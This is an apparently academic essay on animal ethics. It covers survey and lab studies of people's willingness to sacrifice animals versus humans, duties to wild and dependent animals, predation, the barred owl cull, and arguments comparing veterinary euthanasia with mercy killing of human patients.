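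Closeness to the victims doesn't explain the difference between species either. In another study, participants judged whether it was permissible to kill one individual to save five, where all six were either their own brothers, their own dogs, human strangers or unfamiliar dogs. Species made a significant difference to their judgments, but closeness didn't.

Victims' mental capacities still have some influence on people's judgments. When the victims all belonged to an invented alien species, participants were more willing to sacrifice aliens that acted on instinct than aliens with language and long-term plans. Whether the aliens could feel pain made no difference.

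### Graded constraints or the hybrid view

Caviola and colleagues conclude that graded constraints describe most people's judgements better than the hybrid view does, though they don't suggest that anyone consciously applies such a theory. They argue that the ratings for animals should have been close to 7 if people had no constraint against killing them, but most were only slightly above the midpoint. Participants also gave some animals more protection than others, judging it worse to sacrifice dogs than pigs.

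A further study asked whether people are less reluctant to harm pigs or just keener to save as many pigs as possible. Half of its ten stories described harm that would do more good than it prevented. In the other half, the harm would do less good overall but would profit the person who did it, for instance by winning money. The researchers converted each participant's ratings into probabilities of calling the harm immoral, and combined them as follows:

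- Concern for outcomes, *U*, is the probability of condemning harm that does less good, minus the probability of condemning harm that does more good.
- Reluctance to harm, *D*, is the probability of condemning harm that does more good, divided by 1 − *U*.

Applying these formulas to the average ratings gives a reluctance of about 0.85 for humans and 0.57 for pigs, and a concern for outcomes of about 0.25 for humans and 0.34 for pigs. Only the difference in reluctance was large and statistically significant. People therefore seem more willing to sacrifice pigs mainly because they mind harming them less.

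Another study, which included paintings and chairs, weakens the argument from the midpoint of the scale. Participants gave an average of 5.83 to destroying ten objects to save a hundred, compared with 4.70 for animals and 3.28 for humans. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people may have a very weak constraint even against destroying objects. A simpler explanation is that people hesitate to call any destruction "absolutely morally right", even when they think it permissible. If so, the rating for animals is a little over one point below what we should expect with no constraint, rather than more than two points below.

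Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. When the researchers asked for a simple verdict, 80% said it was right to kill ten pigs to save a hundred, and 51% said the same about humans. The 80% could include people who accept the hybrid view as well as people who accept a constraint with a low threshold. Kahane and Caviola acknowledge that some participants were close to utilitarian about animals while others were absolutist. The results are good evidence that the hybrid view is not the common-sense view, but they don't show how many people hold graded constraints.

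### Real mice and imaginary mice

People may not act as they say they would on a questionnaire. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with an electroshock machine connected to two cages. Five mice in one cage would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to redirect the shock to a single mouse in the other. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know this. In this version, 84% pressed the button, whereas 66% of those who read a hypothetical version said they would.

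According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 students answered a series of hypothetical dilemmas a week or two before they came to the laboratory, and their answers did not predict what they did with the mice. This is a reason to be cautious about using surveys to predict behaviour, though people can sincerely judge an act permissible and still be unable to bring themselves to do it.

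Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that earlier experiments had also compared real and hypothetical choices, and that the mouse experiment changed the victims to mice and the harm to electric shocks. Because it had no matching human group, it can show that most students will redirect a shock from five mice to one, but not that they would be less willing to do so with people. The 84% who redirected the shock is close to the 81% who would turn a trolley towards one worker, but the students believed their button was real, whereas the worker's death was imaginary. The experiment also can't show whether people accept the hybrid view, because most people think it permissible to redirect a threat towards one human too.

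Caviola and colleagues compared behaviour towards humans and animals. They told 200 students at Oxford University about a fictitious plan to experiment on either 50 infants or 50 young pigs. The experiments would be painful but not permanently harmful, and would help thousands of the same species. When the subjects were infants, 38% of students wrote arguments for a group opposing the research, compared with 19% when the subjects were pigs. Donations to the group averaged 52p in the infant case and 21p in the pig case.

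### Sacrifice and the difference between killing and letting die

None of these experiments isolates the difference between killing and letting die. Participants in the vaccine study choose between killing ten and letting a hundred die, so the options differ in the number of deaths as well as in how they come about. Someone who refuses to infect the pigs may accept a constraint on killing or may just prefer not to get involved. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* similarly objects that trolley-type dilemmas don't separate a participant's moral principles from a preference for action or inaction.

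The roadside cases would provide a better test. One group could judge a driver who leaves an injured dog to die to save two others, and another group could judge a driver who runs over a trapped dog for the same reason. Two more groups would judge the same cases with humans in place of the dogs. If participants objected to running over the dog much more than to leaving it, they would be applying something like the doctrine of doing and allowing to dogs. Comparing these answers with those about humans would show whether the difference was larger for people. None of the ten studies includes such a comparison.

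### Children

Children give less priority to humans than adults do. In an experiment that Kahane and Caviola describe, 249 American children aged 6 to 10 and 224 adults chose whom to save. When the choice was between one human and a hundred dogs, 61% of adults saved the human, but 71% of children saved the dogs. When it was between one human and one dog, 35% of children saved the dog. Children favoured humans more when the animals were pigs, though 53% still chose a hundred pigs over one person.

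Psychologists in Poland found a similar difference in a 2024 replication. They showed children aged 6 to 9 a toy railway with a human on one track and an animal on the other, and asked where the train should go. With one individual on each track, 58% of the children and 83% of adults spared the human rather than a dog. When the animal was a chimpanzee, 72% of the children and 89% of adults spared the human. The researchers did not specify which way the train would go if nobody intervened, so neither choice is clearly a case of letting die.

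Children might favour humans less than adults do because they care less about species, or because they care less about intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities with a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. Participants in the United States and Spain then chose which of two sinking boats to save. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, adults in both countries favoured the person more strongly than children did. This supports the view that children give less weight to species itself. Spanish children and adults did not differ significantly when the choice was between one person and five monkeys, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

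In the boat cases, people choose whom to rescue and don't have to kill anyone. A child who chooses to save a hundred dogs instead of a man might still refuse to push the man overboard to save them.

### Whether psychology can debunk a moral view

Many philosophers give common moral intuitions some authority unless we have reason to distrust their source. The experiments can therefore weaken the case for the hybrid view by showing that it lacks the common-sense support its defenders often claim, though the view may still be true. McMahan, for example, could defend it by appealing to what respect for persons requires, without relying on what most people think about pigs.

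A *debunking argument* goes further and tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it comes from. Kahane and Caviola consider one directed at the belief that humans matter more than animals:

1. Intuitions that humans matter more reflect concern for mere species membership, and people have them because of group self-interest, a belief that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones, and discomfort about eating meat.
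2. Belonging to a particular species or a powerful group is irrelevant to moral status, and self-interest and discomfort are unlikely to lead us to the moral truth.
3. So these intuitions do not justify believing that humans matter more.

The evidence for the first step includes a study of 257 people in which those who gave more weight to species also tended to hold more racist and sexist attitudes, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 respectively. These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained, and many people who firmly reject racism still put humans first. Kahane and Caviola themselves consider the first step premature and too strong. They conclude more modestly that bias has exaggerated the difference, and that animals' moral status is closer to ours than most people think.

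The second step is a moral claim that no experiment can establish. Someone who thinks species membership matters in itself will say that participants who protected the impaired patients were right to be influenced by species. To answer her, we need arguments such as McMahan's case of the genetically altered chimpanzees.

The results with children suggest that people learn to favour humans as they grow up, but that is little evidence against favouring humans, because we also learn many things that are true. In the Spanish experiment, adults tended to save five less clever people rather than one very clever person, while the children showed no significant tendency to do so. Few of us would conclude from this that adults have been taught to care too much about how many people are saved.

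Even if bias explains part of the difference, we still have to decide which judgement to correct. We could give chimpanzees more protection or give humans with similar minds less. Kahane and Caviola allow that we may also need to lower the high status we intuitively give severely impaired humans. But if someone is more confident that the doctor must not infect the orphan than that the vet may infect the pig, they have a reason to give the pig more protection rather than give the orphan less.

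## Letting animals die: wild animals, dependent animals and culling

Most animals die of hunger, disease or predation. Even if a constraint forbids the vet to infect a healthy pig, people may have no duty to save a wild boar from starving.

### Wildebeest and horses

In 2007 thousands of migrating wildebeest drowned while crossing the Mara River in Kenya. Tourists watched, and nobody seems to have thought they should have helped. Two years later, people readily condemned a family in Buckinghamshire who had neglected 146 horses, ponies and donkeys, 32 of which died. Hedberg recounts in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition* that the philosopher Clare Palmer opens her book on animal ethics with these two cases. Palmer thinks they reveal a *laissez-faire intuition* that people should care for domesticated animals but leave wild ones alone.

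In a summary of her book *Animal Ethics in Context*, Palmer (2011) writes, "What goes on in the wild is not our moral business." On the strongest version of this intuition, we should neither harm wild animals nor help them. Palmer defends a milder version, on which we may help them but don't have to, unless our contact with them has made them worse off. She isn't claiming that help would backfire or that people have better things to do.

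*Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* (Palmer, 2015) argues that we have a general duty not to make animals worse off but no general duty to make them better off at our own expense. Palmer's defence draws on Kamm's idea that harming imposes on the victim, while a duty to help imposes on the agent. On Palmer's view, duties to help arise from particular relations, above all from having made an animal dependent. Someone who breeds a dog that can't feed itself owes it food, much as parents owe food to a child they have brought into the world.

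Palmer's view goes further than the doctrine of doing and allowing, which doesn't excuse every failure to help. On her view, a hiker who lets a wild deer starve usually needs no justification.

### One dog and two deer

Suppose a man could easily save any of three animals. His dog is starving because he has shut it in a yard and stopped feeding it. A wild deer is starving after a hard winter. Another deer is lying by the road with a broken leg because he has just hit it with his car.

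*Welcoming, Wild Animals, and Obligations to Assist* (Milburn, 2021) compares a companion dog, a stray and a wolf. The three have similar minds and suffer to a similar degree, but neglecting one's own dog seems monstrous, while walking past a starving wolf may not even be wrong. Milburn doesn't commit himself to these verdicts, but he thinks they make sense if duties to help depend on relationships.

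The man has the clearest duty to his dog. Leaving it to starve may not be purely a case of letting die, because he shut the dog in and so cut it off from any food it could have found for itself. He has done nothing to the starving deer, so Palmer would say he may feed it but need not.

The driver has a duty to the deer because he injured it. The teaching notes *Palmer, Ch 6* explain that the harm need not be intentional, since what matters is what a person should have known, and anyone driving through woodland at dusk should know that deer may cross the road. The duty is weaker than it would be to an injured pedestrian, partly because an apology means nothing to a deer. But if he drives off and the deer dies, he has let his earlier act become a killing, like the poisoner who could still have warned her victim but didn't.

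Palmer's account is less convincing if the man was driving carefully and the deer leapt out in front of him. In her 2015 paper, "harm" means roughly a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests. He did nothing wrong, so he did not harm the deer in that sense. He would still have a weak reason to help, because he benefits from a road system that predictably injures animals, but every other driver who came past would have the same reason. Most people would probably say that he has more reason to stop than the other drivers do.

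### Strangers in need

If duties to help depended on relationships, it would be hard to explain why a passer-by must rescue a child she has never met from drowning in a pond. Palmer answers that trade, politics and communication now connect nearly all humans in one community. Hedberg objects that a passer-by would have had the same duty many centuries ago, before any such community existed. He also cites Thomas Pogge's example of starving people on Venus. If we discovered them and could help with little sacrifice, we would surely have some duty to do so, although we had played no part in their troubles.

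In *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*, Faria (2015) imagines two buttons that we could press without giving anything up. One would make every human immune to lethal cancers, and the other would protect only those with whom we have morally relevant ties. Palmer's view seems to require us to press only the second. Palmer could reply that both buttons would protect the same people, because everyone belongs to the human community. But Faria points out that some humans can't communicate, cooperate or take part in institutions, and we don't think we may leave them to die.

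Parents have a stronger duty to their own child than to a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that they owe the stranger's child nothing. Hedberg concludes that Palmer's arguments support what he calls the *Gradient View*. On this view, we have a weak duty to help any animal in great need if we can do so with little sacrifice, and the duty is stronger if we have harmed the animal or made it dependent.

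Hedberg's view fits the man and his three animals at least as well as Palmer's does, and it seems to handle easy rescues better. Palmer says that nobody is required to free a wild animal from a snowdrift, though she thinks a compassionate person will often help an animal they come across. But if freeing the animal would take a minute, someone who walked past would seem to need some excuse. Small sacrifices add up, however, as they do for Rachels's record buyer, so Hedberg needs a limit on how much weak duties can demand in total.

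Even Palmer's view may require a good deal of help for wild animals. Climate change has harmed many of them, and she accepts that this may give people duties to them, though weaker ones than a breeder has to a dog. Milburn adds that people who have long encouraged wild animals into their gardens and parks acquire some responsibility for them. These people may have a reason not to let those places become wild again if the animals would suffer.

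### Predators and prey

If we have some reason to save a deer from a snowdrift, we may also have a reason to save it from a wolf. McMahan, in *The Moral Problem of Predation*, argues for this as follows:

1. Suffering and early death are bad for an animal, whatever causes them.
2. Anyone who can prevent them has some reason to do so.
3. Predators cause a vast amount of both.
4. So we have a reason to reduce predation where this would not do more harm than good.

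McMahan claims that there is a reason, not that anyone has a duty to act on it now. He also thinks that our reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than our reason to prevent it, so his argument is compatible with the doctrine of doing and allowing. He suggests that people could let predatory species die out, preferably by sterilising them, or one day alter their genes so that their descendants eat plants.

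Most people find this absurd. McMahan replies that self-interest and prejudice have distorted common beliefs about animals, and that people often sympathize with the prey. He mentions a video in which a herd of buffalo drives off lions that are about to kill a calf. Viewers are relieved when the calf escapes, although the lions may go hungry.

His main argument rests on suffering alone, although he believes the loss of life matters too. This is sensible, because on his account most animals have only a weak time-relative interest in their future. There would be much less reason to stop predators if they killed painlessly.

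The most common reply is that we don't know enough to interfere. Without predators, deer might multiply until they starved, which could be worse for them than being eaten. McMahan considers this a strong objection to almost any attempt to reduce predation now, but not a permanent one. Ecologists may learn to do what now seems impossible, just as physicists learned to get power from splitting atoms after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea as "moonshine" in 1933. Palmer agrees that ignorance can't justify leaving wild animals alone in every case, since we could expect vaccinating them against a very painful disease, for example, to do more good than harm.

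Sometimes any choice people make will affect predation. Inbreeding had almost wiped out the wolves on an island in Lake Superior, and the moose were multiplying. Three ecologists proposed bringing in more wolves to protect the island's plants and the animals that depend on them. McMahan points out that they didn't mention the suffering of the moose. He would rather limit the moose's numbers by sterilising them once this is practical, but he concedes that until then more wolves might be the less cruel option. The US National Park Service moved 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019.

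Another reply appeals to respect for wild lives. Regan thought that wildlife managers should let animals be because the animals are generally competent to run their own lives. McMahan answers that a prey *species* may survive without help, but many of its members don't, and in some species only about 1% reach adulthood. He compares the appeal to respect with the principle that foreigners shouldn't interfere in another country's affairs, which doesn't justify standing by while one group massacres another. The comparison is unfair to lions because they must kill to survive.

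This suggests interfering with predation may wrong the predator. According to the notes *Palmer, Ch 8*, Palmer thinks someone who sees a magpie attacking blue tits must not protect them by harming the magpie. But not every way of reducing predation harms a predator. In *What the Wild Things Are*, MacClellan (2013) objects that although Palmer's view doesn't require people to redesign nature, it may permit them to. If scientists could painlessly ensure that the next generation of lions ate grass, Palmer's principle against harming existing lions would not clearly forbid it. Anyone who thinks this would be wrong needs to appeal to something besides the welfare of individual animals.

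The value of a species might be a reason not to eliminate predators. McMahan grants that a species may be valuable in itself, apart from any good it does anyone, but argues that other values can outweigh this. He imagines a rare carnivore that eats only the people of one remote region. Those people may surely wipe it out to protect their children. If human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, he thinks, animal suffering can too. Someone could reply that human lives matter far more than zebras' lives, but McMahan can point to the enormous number of zebras that lions would kill over the centuries.

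Some environmentalists would reject this way of counting. New Statesman (2020) describes an ecological view on which suffering and death are facts of life that people must learn to accept, but adds that a bullet through the heart is still clearly against a deer's interests. McMahan makes a similar point about wolves and moose. We can use ecology to predict what will happen to an island without wolves, but not to determine whether a moose's pain is bad.

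### If only totals count

Anyone who holds the hybrid view faces a dilemma about wild animals, because the view implies that letting a zebra die is as serious as killing it. Woollard develops this dilemma from an argument by Alison Hills against utilitarianism.

Suppose a woman could save hundreds of zebras from being eaten alive, but only by giving up her career. If the zebras' suffering outweighs her career, she must give it up for good, because there will always be more zebras to save. If her career outweighs their suffering, she may also inflict the same suffering on hundreds of zebras whenever her career requires it. Hardly anyone accepts either result.

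The first result is especially odd on the hybrid view, which applies the doctrine of doing and allowing to people. Under that doctrine, she may put her career before saving strangers' lives. If she had no similar permission with animals, she would have to do more for zebras than for people.

Woollard's solution is a *minimal* doctrine of doing and allowing, which keeps only the part of her rationale that protects the agent. The woman may refuse to rescue the zebras to protect her career, because her body and resources belong to her. A ban on torturing zebras doesn't put her body or resources at their service, so protecting her career would not justify torturing them. This argument requires only that zebras can be harmed in a way that matters morally, not that their bodies belong to them.

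The minimal doctrine is a good response to the problem, but it changes the hybrid view. The total good would still determine whether to kill one zebra to save two, but no longer how much a person must give up to save a zebra. The doctrine also protects zebras only weakly, since Woollard allows that a person might be justified in harming them to avoid a fairly small loss.

Other people accept the consequences of judging actions by total welfare. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that the best utilitarian reasons for respecting constraints mostly apply to humans. If people learned that somebody had killed an innocent person for the greater good, they would become frightened and trust one another less, whereas animals driven out by a bulldozer can't warn animals elsewhere. The essay therefore favours destroying some habitats, on the grounds that this would prevent far more suffering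 in future generations than it would cause. But that depends on whether most wild animals' lives are worse than no life at all, which is very hard to establish. If they aren't, bulldozing a forest prevents many good lives as well as killing the animals there.

### Barred owls and spotted owls

The minimal doctrine does little to settle what a government agency may do to wild animals, because an agency has no career to protect. In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan for trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. Barred owls spread west from eastern North America during the twentieth century. They are larger and more aggressive than the threatened northern spotted owl and drive it from the old forests where it nests.

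There is good evidence that shooting barred owls slows the decline of spotted owls. In an experiment that David Wiens and colleagues published in 2021, researchers removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas. Spotted owl numbers there then fell by 0.2% a year, compared with 12.1% a year where barred owls remained.

Animal welfare groups have challenged the plan in court. In October 2025 the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution that would have overturned it. The plan allows the killing but doesn't require it, so the number of owls shot depends on funding and on which agencies, tribes and landowners take part.

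Unlike the workman on the side track in the trolley case, the barred owls are themselves the threat, though a blameless one. The bystander on the footbridge uses the fat man as a means, but the shooters don't use the barred owls that way, since the spotted owls would do just as well if the barred owls had never arrived. In this respect the plan is more like defending someone against an attacker who can't help what he is doing, which many people find easier to justify than killing a bystander.

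The numbers are much less favourable than in a trolley case. In 2024 federal officials estimated that about 7,100 spotted owls were left, so the plan allows shooters to kill more than 60 barred owls for each living spotted owl. The plan will also allow more spotted owls to hatch over its 30 years, but without it barred owls would live in the same forests, probably in greater numbers because each needs less space. Barred owls mostly drive spotted owls away and stop them from breeding, rather than killing them, so the plan does more to increase the future number of spotted owls than to save them from death.

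The plan's main purpose is to save the spotted owl as a species. A species isn't an individual that can suffer or lose its future, so neither graded constraints nor the hybrid view gives it any weight of its own. If we count only individual owls, the plan looks hard to justify even without a constraint against killing them. Its defenders have to argue that the species' survival outweighs hundreds of thousands of deaths. Most people would never accept a similar argument about humans. They wouldn't shoot the members of a more successful culture to preserve a dying one, however much they valued the dying culture.

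Human responsibility may strengthen the case for the plan. People cut down much of the spotted owls' forest, and probably helped barred owls to cross the Great Plains by planting trees and suppressing fires. In an example from Palmer's book, a disease will wipe out a herd of elk unless someone kills a few to stop it spreading. She thinks killing them would be wrong if the disease was natural, because it would harm some animals to help others. If people had introduced the disease, she thinks killing them would be required, because human activity will kill some elk in any case and it is better to kill fewer. This reasoning doesn't fit the owls well, because killing a few elk reduces the number of deaths that people cause, while shooting barred owls increases it.

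The owls' prey complicates the calculation further. An owl eats hundreds of small animals a year, so anyone who counts individuals has to count voles and flying squirrels as well as owls. If removing barred owls left fewer owls overall, McMahan's argument might support the plan for a reason unrelated to saving spotted owls, provided that the voles and squirrels didn't starve instead.

### Full shelters

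Some animal shelters accept every dog and kill healthy ones when they run out of room, while others kill no healthy dogs but turn new ones away when they are full. American shelters usually call themselves "no-kill" if at least 90% of the animals they take in leave alive; the animals they refuse aren't counted. The doctrine of doing and allowing seems to favour refusing a dog, since the shelter then at most lets it die, and Palmer's view suggests that a shelter owes more to a dog already in its care than to one it hasn't taken in. But a dog that starves on the street suffers more than one that dies by injection, so not killing a dog doesn't by itself mean the shelter has treated it better. The number of dogs saved also matters, but a shelter that kills a healthy dog to make room for another saves only one by killing one, which is no gain even in total unless the new dog had more to lose.

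## Mercy killing: the comparison between animals and human patients

A shelter that kills a healthy dog to make room for another doesn't do it for that dog's sake. Vets give the same injection to dogs that are dying in pain, and hardly anyone objects. People who have watched both a pet and a parent die sometimes ask why the pet had the easier death. Selter, Persson and colleagues (2021), in *Dying like a dog*, find the question in newspapers, blogs and interviews. The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

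1. If an animal is suffering and nobody can relieve it, it is kind to kill the animal and cruel to let it die slowly.
2. Some human patients suffer in the same way and do not differ from the animal in any relevant respect.
3. So it can be kind to kill them too.

People who use this argument usually want to show that the killing would be permissible as well as kind. Showing that it is permissible takes a further step, because a kind act can still be wrong.

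Rachels argued for a similar conclusion from medical cases. A man with incurable throat cancer will die within days whatever anyone does. Drugs no longer control his pain, and he asks his doctor to end it. On the conventional view, the doctor may stop treatment because it would be wrong to prolong the man's agony. But without treatment, the man may take longer to die, and suffer more, than he would after a lethal injection. Rachels thinks that once the doctor has accepted the man's death in order to spare him pain, the same reason favours the injection.

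Even a defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing can accept this, since the injection arguably doesn't harm the man. But the argument assumes that letting him die would be more painful, which depends on how well his doctors can look after him.

### What vets call euthanasia

In one study of over 29,000 dogs in the UK, 89% died by euthanasia (Cooney and Kipperman, 2023, *Ethical and Practical Considerations Associated with Companion Animal Euthanasia*). In most countries, doctors may not kill a patient at all. Vets use the word "euthanasia" for more than mercy killing, so the 89% figure doesn't by itself show how widely people accept the first premise.

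The veterinary ethicists Persson, Selter and colleagues (2020) distinguish two definitions of euthanasia in *Philosophy of a “Good Death” in Small Animals*. The narrow definition covers only cases where a vet painlessly kills an animal because death is in its interest. The broad one also covers healthy animals that vets kill because the owner finds them inconvenient, there are too many of them or they behave badly. The broad definition describes what vets do, but under it a "good death" means little more than a painless one. The American Veterinary Medical Association requires both a humane method and an intention to serve the animal's interest or welfare, but in its guidelines it declines to evaluate the reasons for killing.

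The law in many places encourages the broad use by treating pets as property, though Germany requires a reasonable cause for killing an animal. Cooney and Kipperman cite a survey in which 93% of North American vets had received a euthanasia request they considered inappropriate, and another in which 71% of UK vets had carried out a request they wanted to refuse. We therefore can't infer from the 89% how many of those dogs were better off dead.

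Foot (1977), in *Euthanasia*, objects to similarly loose language about humans. If "euthanasia" meant only a quiet and easy death, a murderer who drugged his victim first could claim to have practised it. Nazi officials used the word for gassing some 275,000 people whom they considered useless. Foot insists that euthanasia must be for the sake of the one who dies. The argument from animals needs the same restriction, because killing a healthy dog when its owner moves house is not done for the dog's sake.

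### When death is good for the one who dies

Foot also tries to explain how death could be good for anyone. We normally benefit an animal by saving its life, for example by scaring off a predator. But we wouldn't say we had benefited it by keeping it alive unconscious, or in such constant pain that it couldn't live in an ordinary way. She applies a similar test to people. A life can be good for someone even if it contains more evil than good, but it needs a minimum of basic goods, such as food, rest, the support of other people and some hope. Illness can remove these, since a patient may be so overwhelmed by pain or nausea that he can't enjoy food or respond to "even the most loving voice".

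If Foot is right, the second premise is true of some patients as far as their own good is concerned. Death usually takes more from a person than from a dog, because people have plans. This is a good reason not to kill a patient who could live well for years, but it matters much less for the man with throat cancer, who has only a few days left and will spend them in agony.

A патient's last days might still have a value for him that they couldn't have for a dog. The philosopher Thomas Cavanaugh, whom Selter and colleagues quote, thinks a pet gains nothing from dying because it can't reflect on it, whereas a person can grow through facing death. Some founders of the hospice movement thought so too. This is a reason to offer patients time and company, but it is hard to see why patients who don't want this kind of growth should have to endure pain for it. It also gives no reason to treat a patient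 with advanced dementia differently from a dog, since she can't reflect on her death either.

Experiments suggest that people weigh pain against death differently for animals and humans. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, report three studies with 472 participants. In the first, participants compared someone who shoots random victims, killing them instantly and painlessly, with someone who tortures them and lets them go. Both act purely for fun. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), the average was 3.00 for animal victims and 4.53 for human victims.

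The second study used 22 specific victims, including a cow, a police dog, a bus driver and a baby. Participants judged torture worse than killing for every animal. On average they also judged it worse for humans, but the difference was only about half as large. The first study's result for humans therefore didn't replicate. Judgements about babies, children and people with severe mental disabilities most resembled those about animals. In the third study, participants compared victims with one another. How much they thought a victim could feel predicted how strongly they condemned both torture and killing. Whether the victim was human made a further difference for killing, but hardly any for torture.

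If people think that death, compared with pain, is less bad for a dog than for a person, it isn't surprising that they are more willing to end a dog's pain by killing it. But nothing suggested that the victims in these studies were dying, and nobody killed them out of mercy. The results help to explain why we treat dogs and people differently in general, but they don't settle whether we should do so when both are dying in pain. Participants in the second study also thought it worse for someone to torture *them* than to kill them, so the priority we give to human life may weaken when we imagine the suffering as our own.

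### Consent and the wounded soldier

The philosopher John Shand argues that if consent matters, it should be easier to justify killing a patient who asks to die than a dog, which can't ask. People often use the same difference to argue the opposite, that the comparison fails because the dog can't consent and the patient can. But someone who lets a vet kill her dog without its consent needs another reason for refusing the patient.

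Consent also counts against the argument, because a person who can ask to die can also refuse. In one of Foot's examples, a retreating army has to abandon its wounded in a desert or in the snow, where they will starve or be captured by a cruel enemy. Soldiers in this position have often shot their comrades out of mercy. But if one of the wounded demands to be left alive, Foot thinks the others clearly have no right to shoot him, even if he would be better off dead.

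She explains this by distinguishing two virtues. *Justice* concerns what people owe one another, including not interfering with them, while *charity* is concern for other people's good. Charity would favour shooting the soldier, but justice forbids it, because where someone has a right, his will counts rather than anyone's estimate of what would benefit him. His comrades may still be free to withhold a drug that would prolong his life, since his right to be left alone doesn't entitle him to the drug. The difference between active and passive euthanasia therefore matters morally, regardless of which causes more suffering.

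Foot also gives this answer to Rachels. It might be more humane not to repay a man who will ruin himself with the money, but he has a right to it. She also thinks killing someone for his own good is harder to justify than killing someone for the good of others. A driver may steer a runaway vehicle away from several people and towards one, but may not steer it at a man to spare him a miserable future if he wants to live.

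If the soldier asks for the bullet, he waives his right and justice no longer forbids it. Charity might still forbid it, because a patient who asks to die may be wrong about his illness, temporarily depressed, or anxious not to burden his family. Foot accepts, however, that in some cases neither virtue rules out killing a patient at his own request. So the second premise is false of patients who want to live, however much they suffer, but Foot gives no reason to reject it for those who have a settled wish to die and are right that death would be good for them.

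Some writers call an animal's euthanasia "voluntary" when its owner agrees to it, but Persson and colleagues would rather not use the word for animals at all, since an owner's agreement isn't the animal's. If a dog had the kind of right to life Foot describes, which only its holder can waive, it would always be wrong for a vet to put the dog to sleep, because a dog can't waive a right. Few of us believe that. We seem to think that a dog's own good protects it from being killed, so the protection lapses when death is better for it.

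### Patients who cannot consent

Like animals, babies and people with advanced dementia can't waive a right. These patients are the hardest case for anyone who accepts mercy killing for animals but rejects it for humans.

Foot holds that killing patients who can't tell us whether they want to live, even for their own good, is never justified unless they consented beforehand. We infringe a man's right by taking something he owns, even if he can't tell us whether he wants to keep it, and she thinks the same is true of taking his life. She applies this even to newborns whose lives hold nothing but misery. She knew of cases in which hospital staff had watched such a baby die slowly of dehydration because they felt unable to give a lethal injection, and she says they would have had no right to give it. She sees no solution except to appoint guardians who could decide for the baby, though she would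 be reluctant to support this while people so readily assume that a disabled baby's life is worthless.

Once guardians may consent for a patient, it is hard to argue that the patient's own lack of consent is decisive. A surgeon who cuts a baby open to save its life, with its parents' agreement, doesn't violate its right to be left alone, even though the baby never agreed and would object if it could feel the knife. If parents may authorise surgery because it is good for the baby, we need to know why they may never authorise a lethal injection when death would be good for it. Perhaps the reason is that people are more likely to be wrong about death and can't undo the mistake, which is a serious reason for caution but also applies to dogs.

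The Dutch veterinarian Frans Stafleu compares an 89-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease and an old dog with cancer and arthritis. He assumes that they suffer similarly and have similar mental abilities. Everyone around them hopes they will die soon. The vet euthanizes the dog, while the woman's doctors wait for her to die of pneumonia. Stafleu thinks both should be put to sleep. He allows only that we may wait somewhat longer with the woman, because she once had a view about her own death and we are uneasy about not knowing what it was.

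Her earlier values surely matter more than that. If she always opposed euthanasia, that is a reason not to kill her at all, and if she asked for it in writing, that is a reason not to wait. A dog has no past values to consult, but neither does a newborn, so this difference between animals and human patients doesn't apply to newborns.

A patient's past values can also conflict with their present ones. For *End-of-life decisions*, Selter, Persson and colleagues (2023) asked 26 German health workers from human and veterinary medicine, split into seven mixed groups, to discuss a Dutch case. A 74-year-old woman had stated in writing that she wanted euthanasia if her dementia progressed. Later, whenever asked, she said she didn't want to die yet. Her doctor and family eventually decided that she had reached the state she had described, and the doctor killed her while she protested and fought back.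 Most of the doctors and vets condemned this, while the nurses from both fields tended to be torn. One vet said that vets do much the same every time they hold an animal down for a lethal injection, since nobody knows whether it wants to die. Another replied that it isn't her job to kill an animal that can still resist that hard.

Selter and colleagues describe a paradox in how doctors and vets handle doubt about what a patient would want. When they don't know, doctors keep the patient alive, while vets end the animal's life. The two rules can't both be right for patients with similar minds and prospects unless the patients differ in some other relevant way.

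In *Killing Kira, Letting Tom Go?*, Persson, Selter and colleagues (2022) surveyed 673 people, asking them to choose a treatment for six imaginary patients with the same fatal lung disease. The options were a lethal tablet, sedation until death, no treatment, or a drug with a 70% chance of a cure. For most of the patients, the drug would also cause six months of severe side effects. More than 80% of participants chose the drug for a baby and for a child of 11, and more than half chose it for a human of 70 and a dog of two. For an 11-year-old dog and a human in an irreversible coma, most chose the lethal tablet or sedation.

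Age and prospects seem to have mattered to these participants at least as much as species. But the baby was expected to grow up, so the survey doesn't show what they would have chosen for a baby whose mind would never develop beyond a dog's. The comparison with animals is hardest to avoid in that case because of species overlap.

### Hospices for pets and sedation for people

Some vets and owners now reject the first premise. An animal hospice movement, modeled on hospices for people, began in the United States in the 1990s. Most of its supporters treat pain relief as a way to postpone euthanasia, but a smaller and increasingly influential group prefers to keep the animal comfortable until it dies of its illness. Over the same period, more human patients have come to want the quick, painless death that vets provide. Selter and colleagues conclude that veterinary and medical ideas of a good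 death are converging.

The German groups discussed both trends. One vet said that when she visits a home to put a dog down, a bedridden grandmother sometimes asks whether she could have the same. An intensive care nurse thought animals often had a more pleasant death than people. Most of the vets were hostile to hospice care as a replacement for euthanasia. One, a cancer specialist, pointed out that a person dying at home may have strong painkillers and regular visits from a palliative doctor, while she can't send a dog's owner home with morphine. In her experience, cats that vets don't euthanise take "forever" to die. A vet in another group had let her own cat die naturally and said it fell asleep peacefully.

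The available care therefore matters to the argument. Killing a dog may be the only way to end its pain, even when a person with the same illness could be made comfortable. Unlike a person, a dog also can't understand that a painful treatment will help it later. But the difference in care depends on circumstances. It disappears for patients whose pain no drug can control or who live where nobody offers good palliative care, and it would shrink if vets could do more for dogs.

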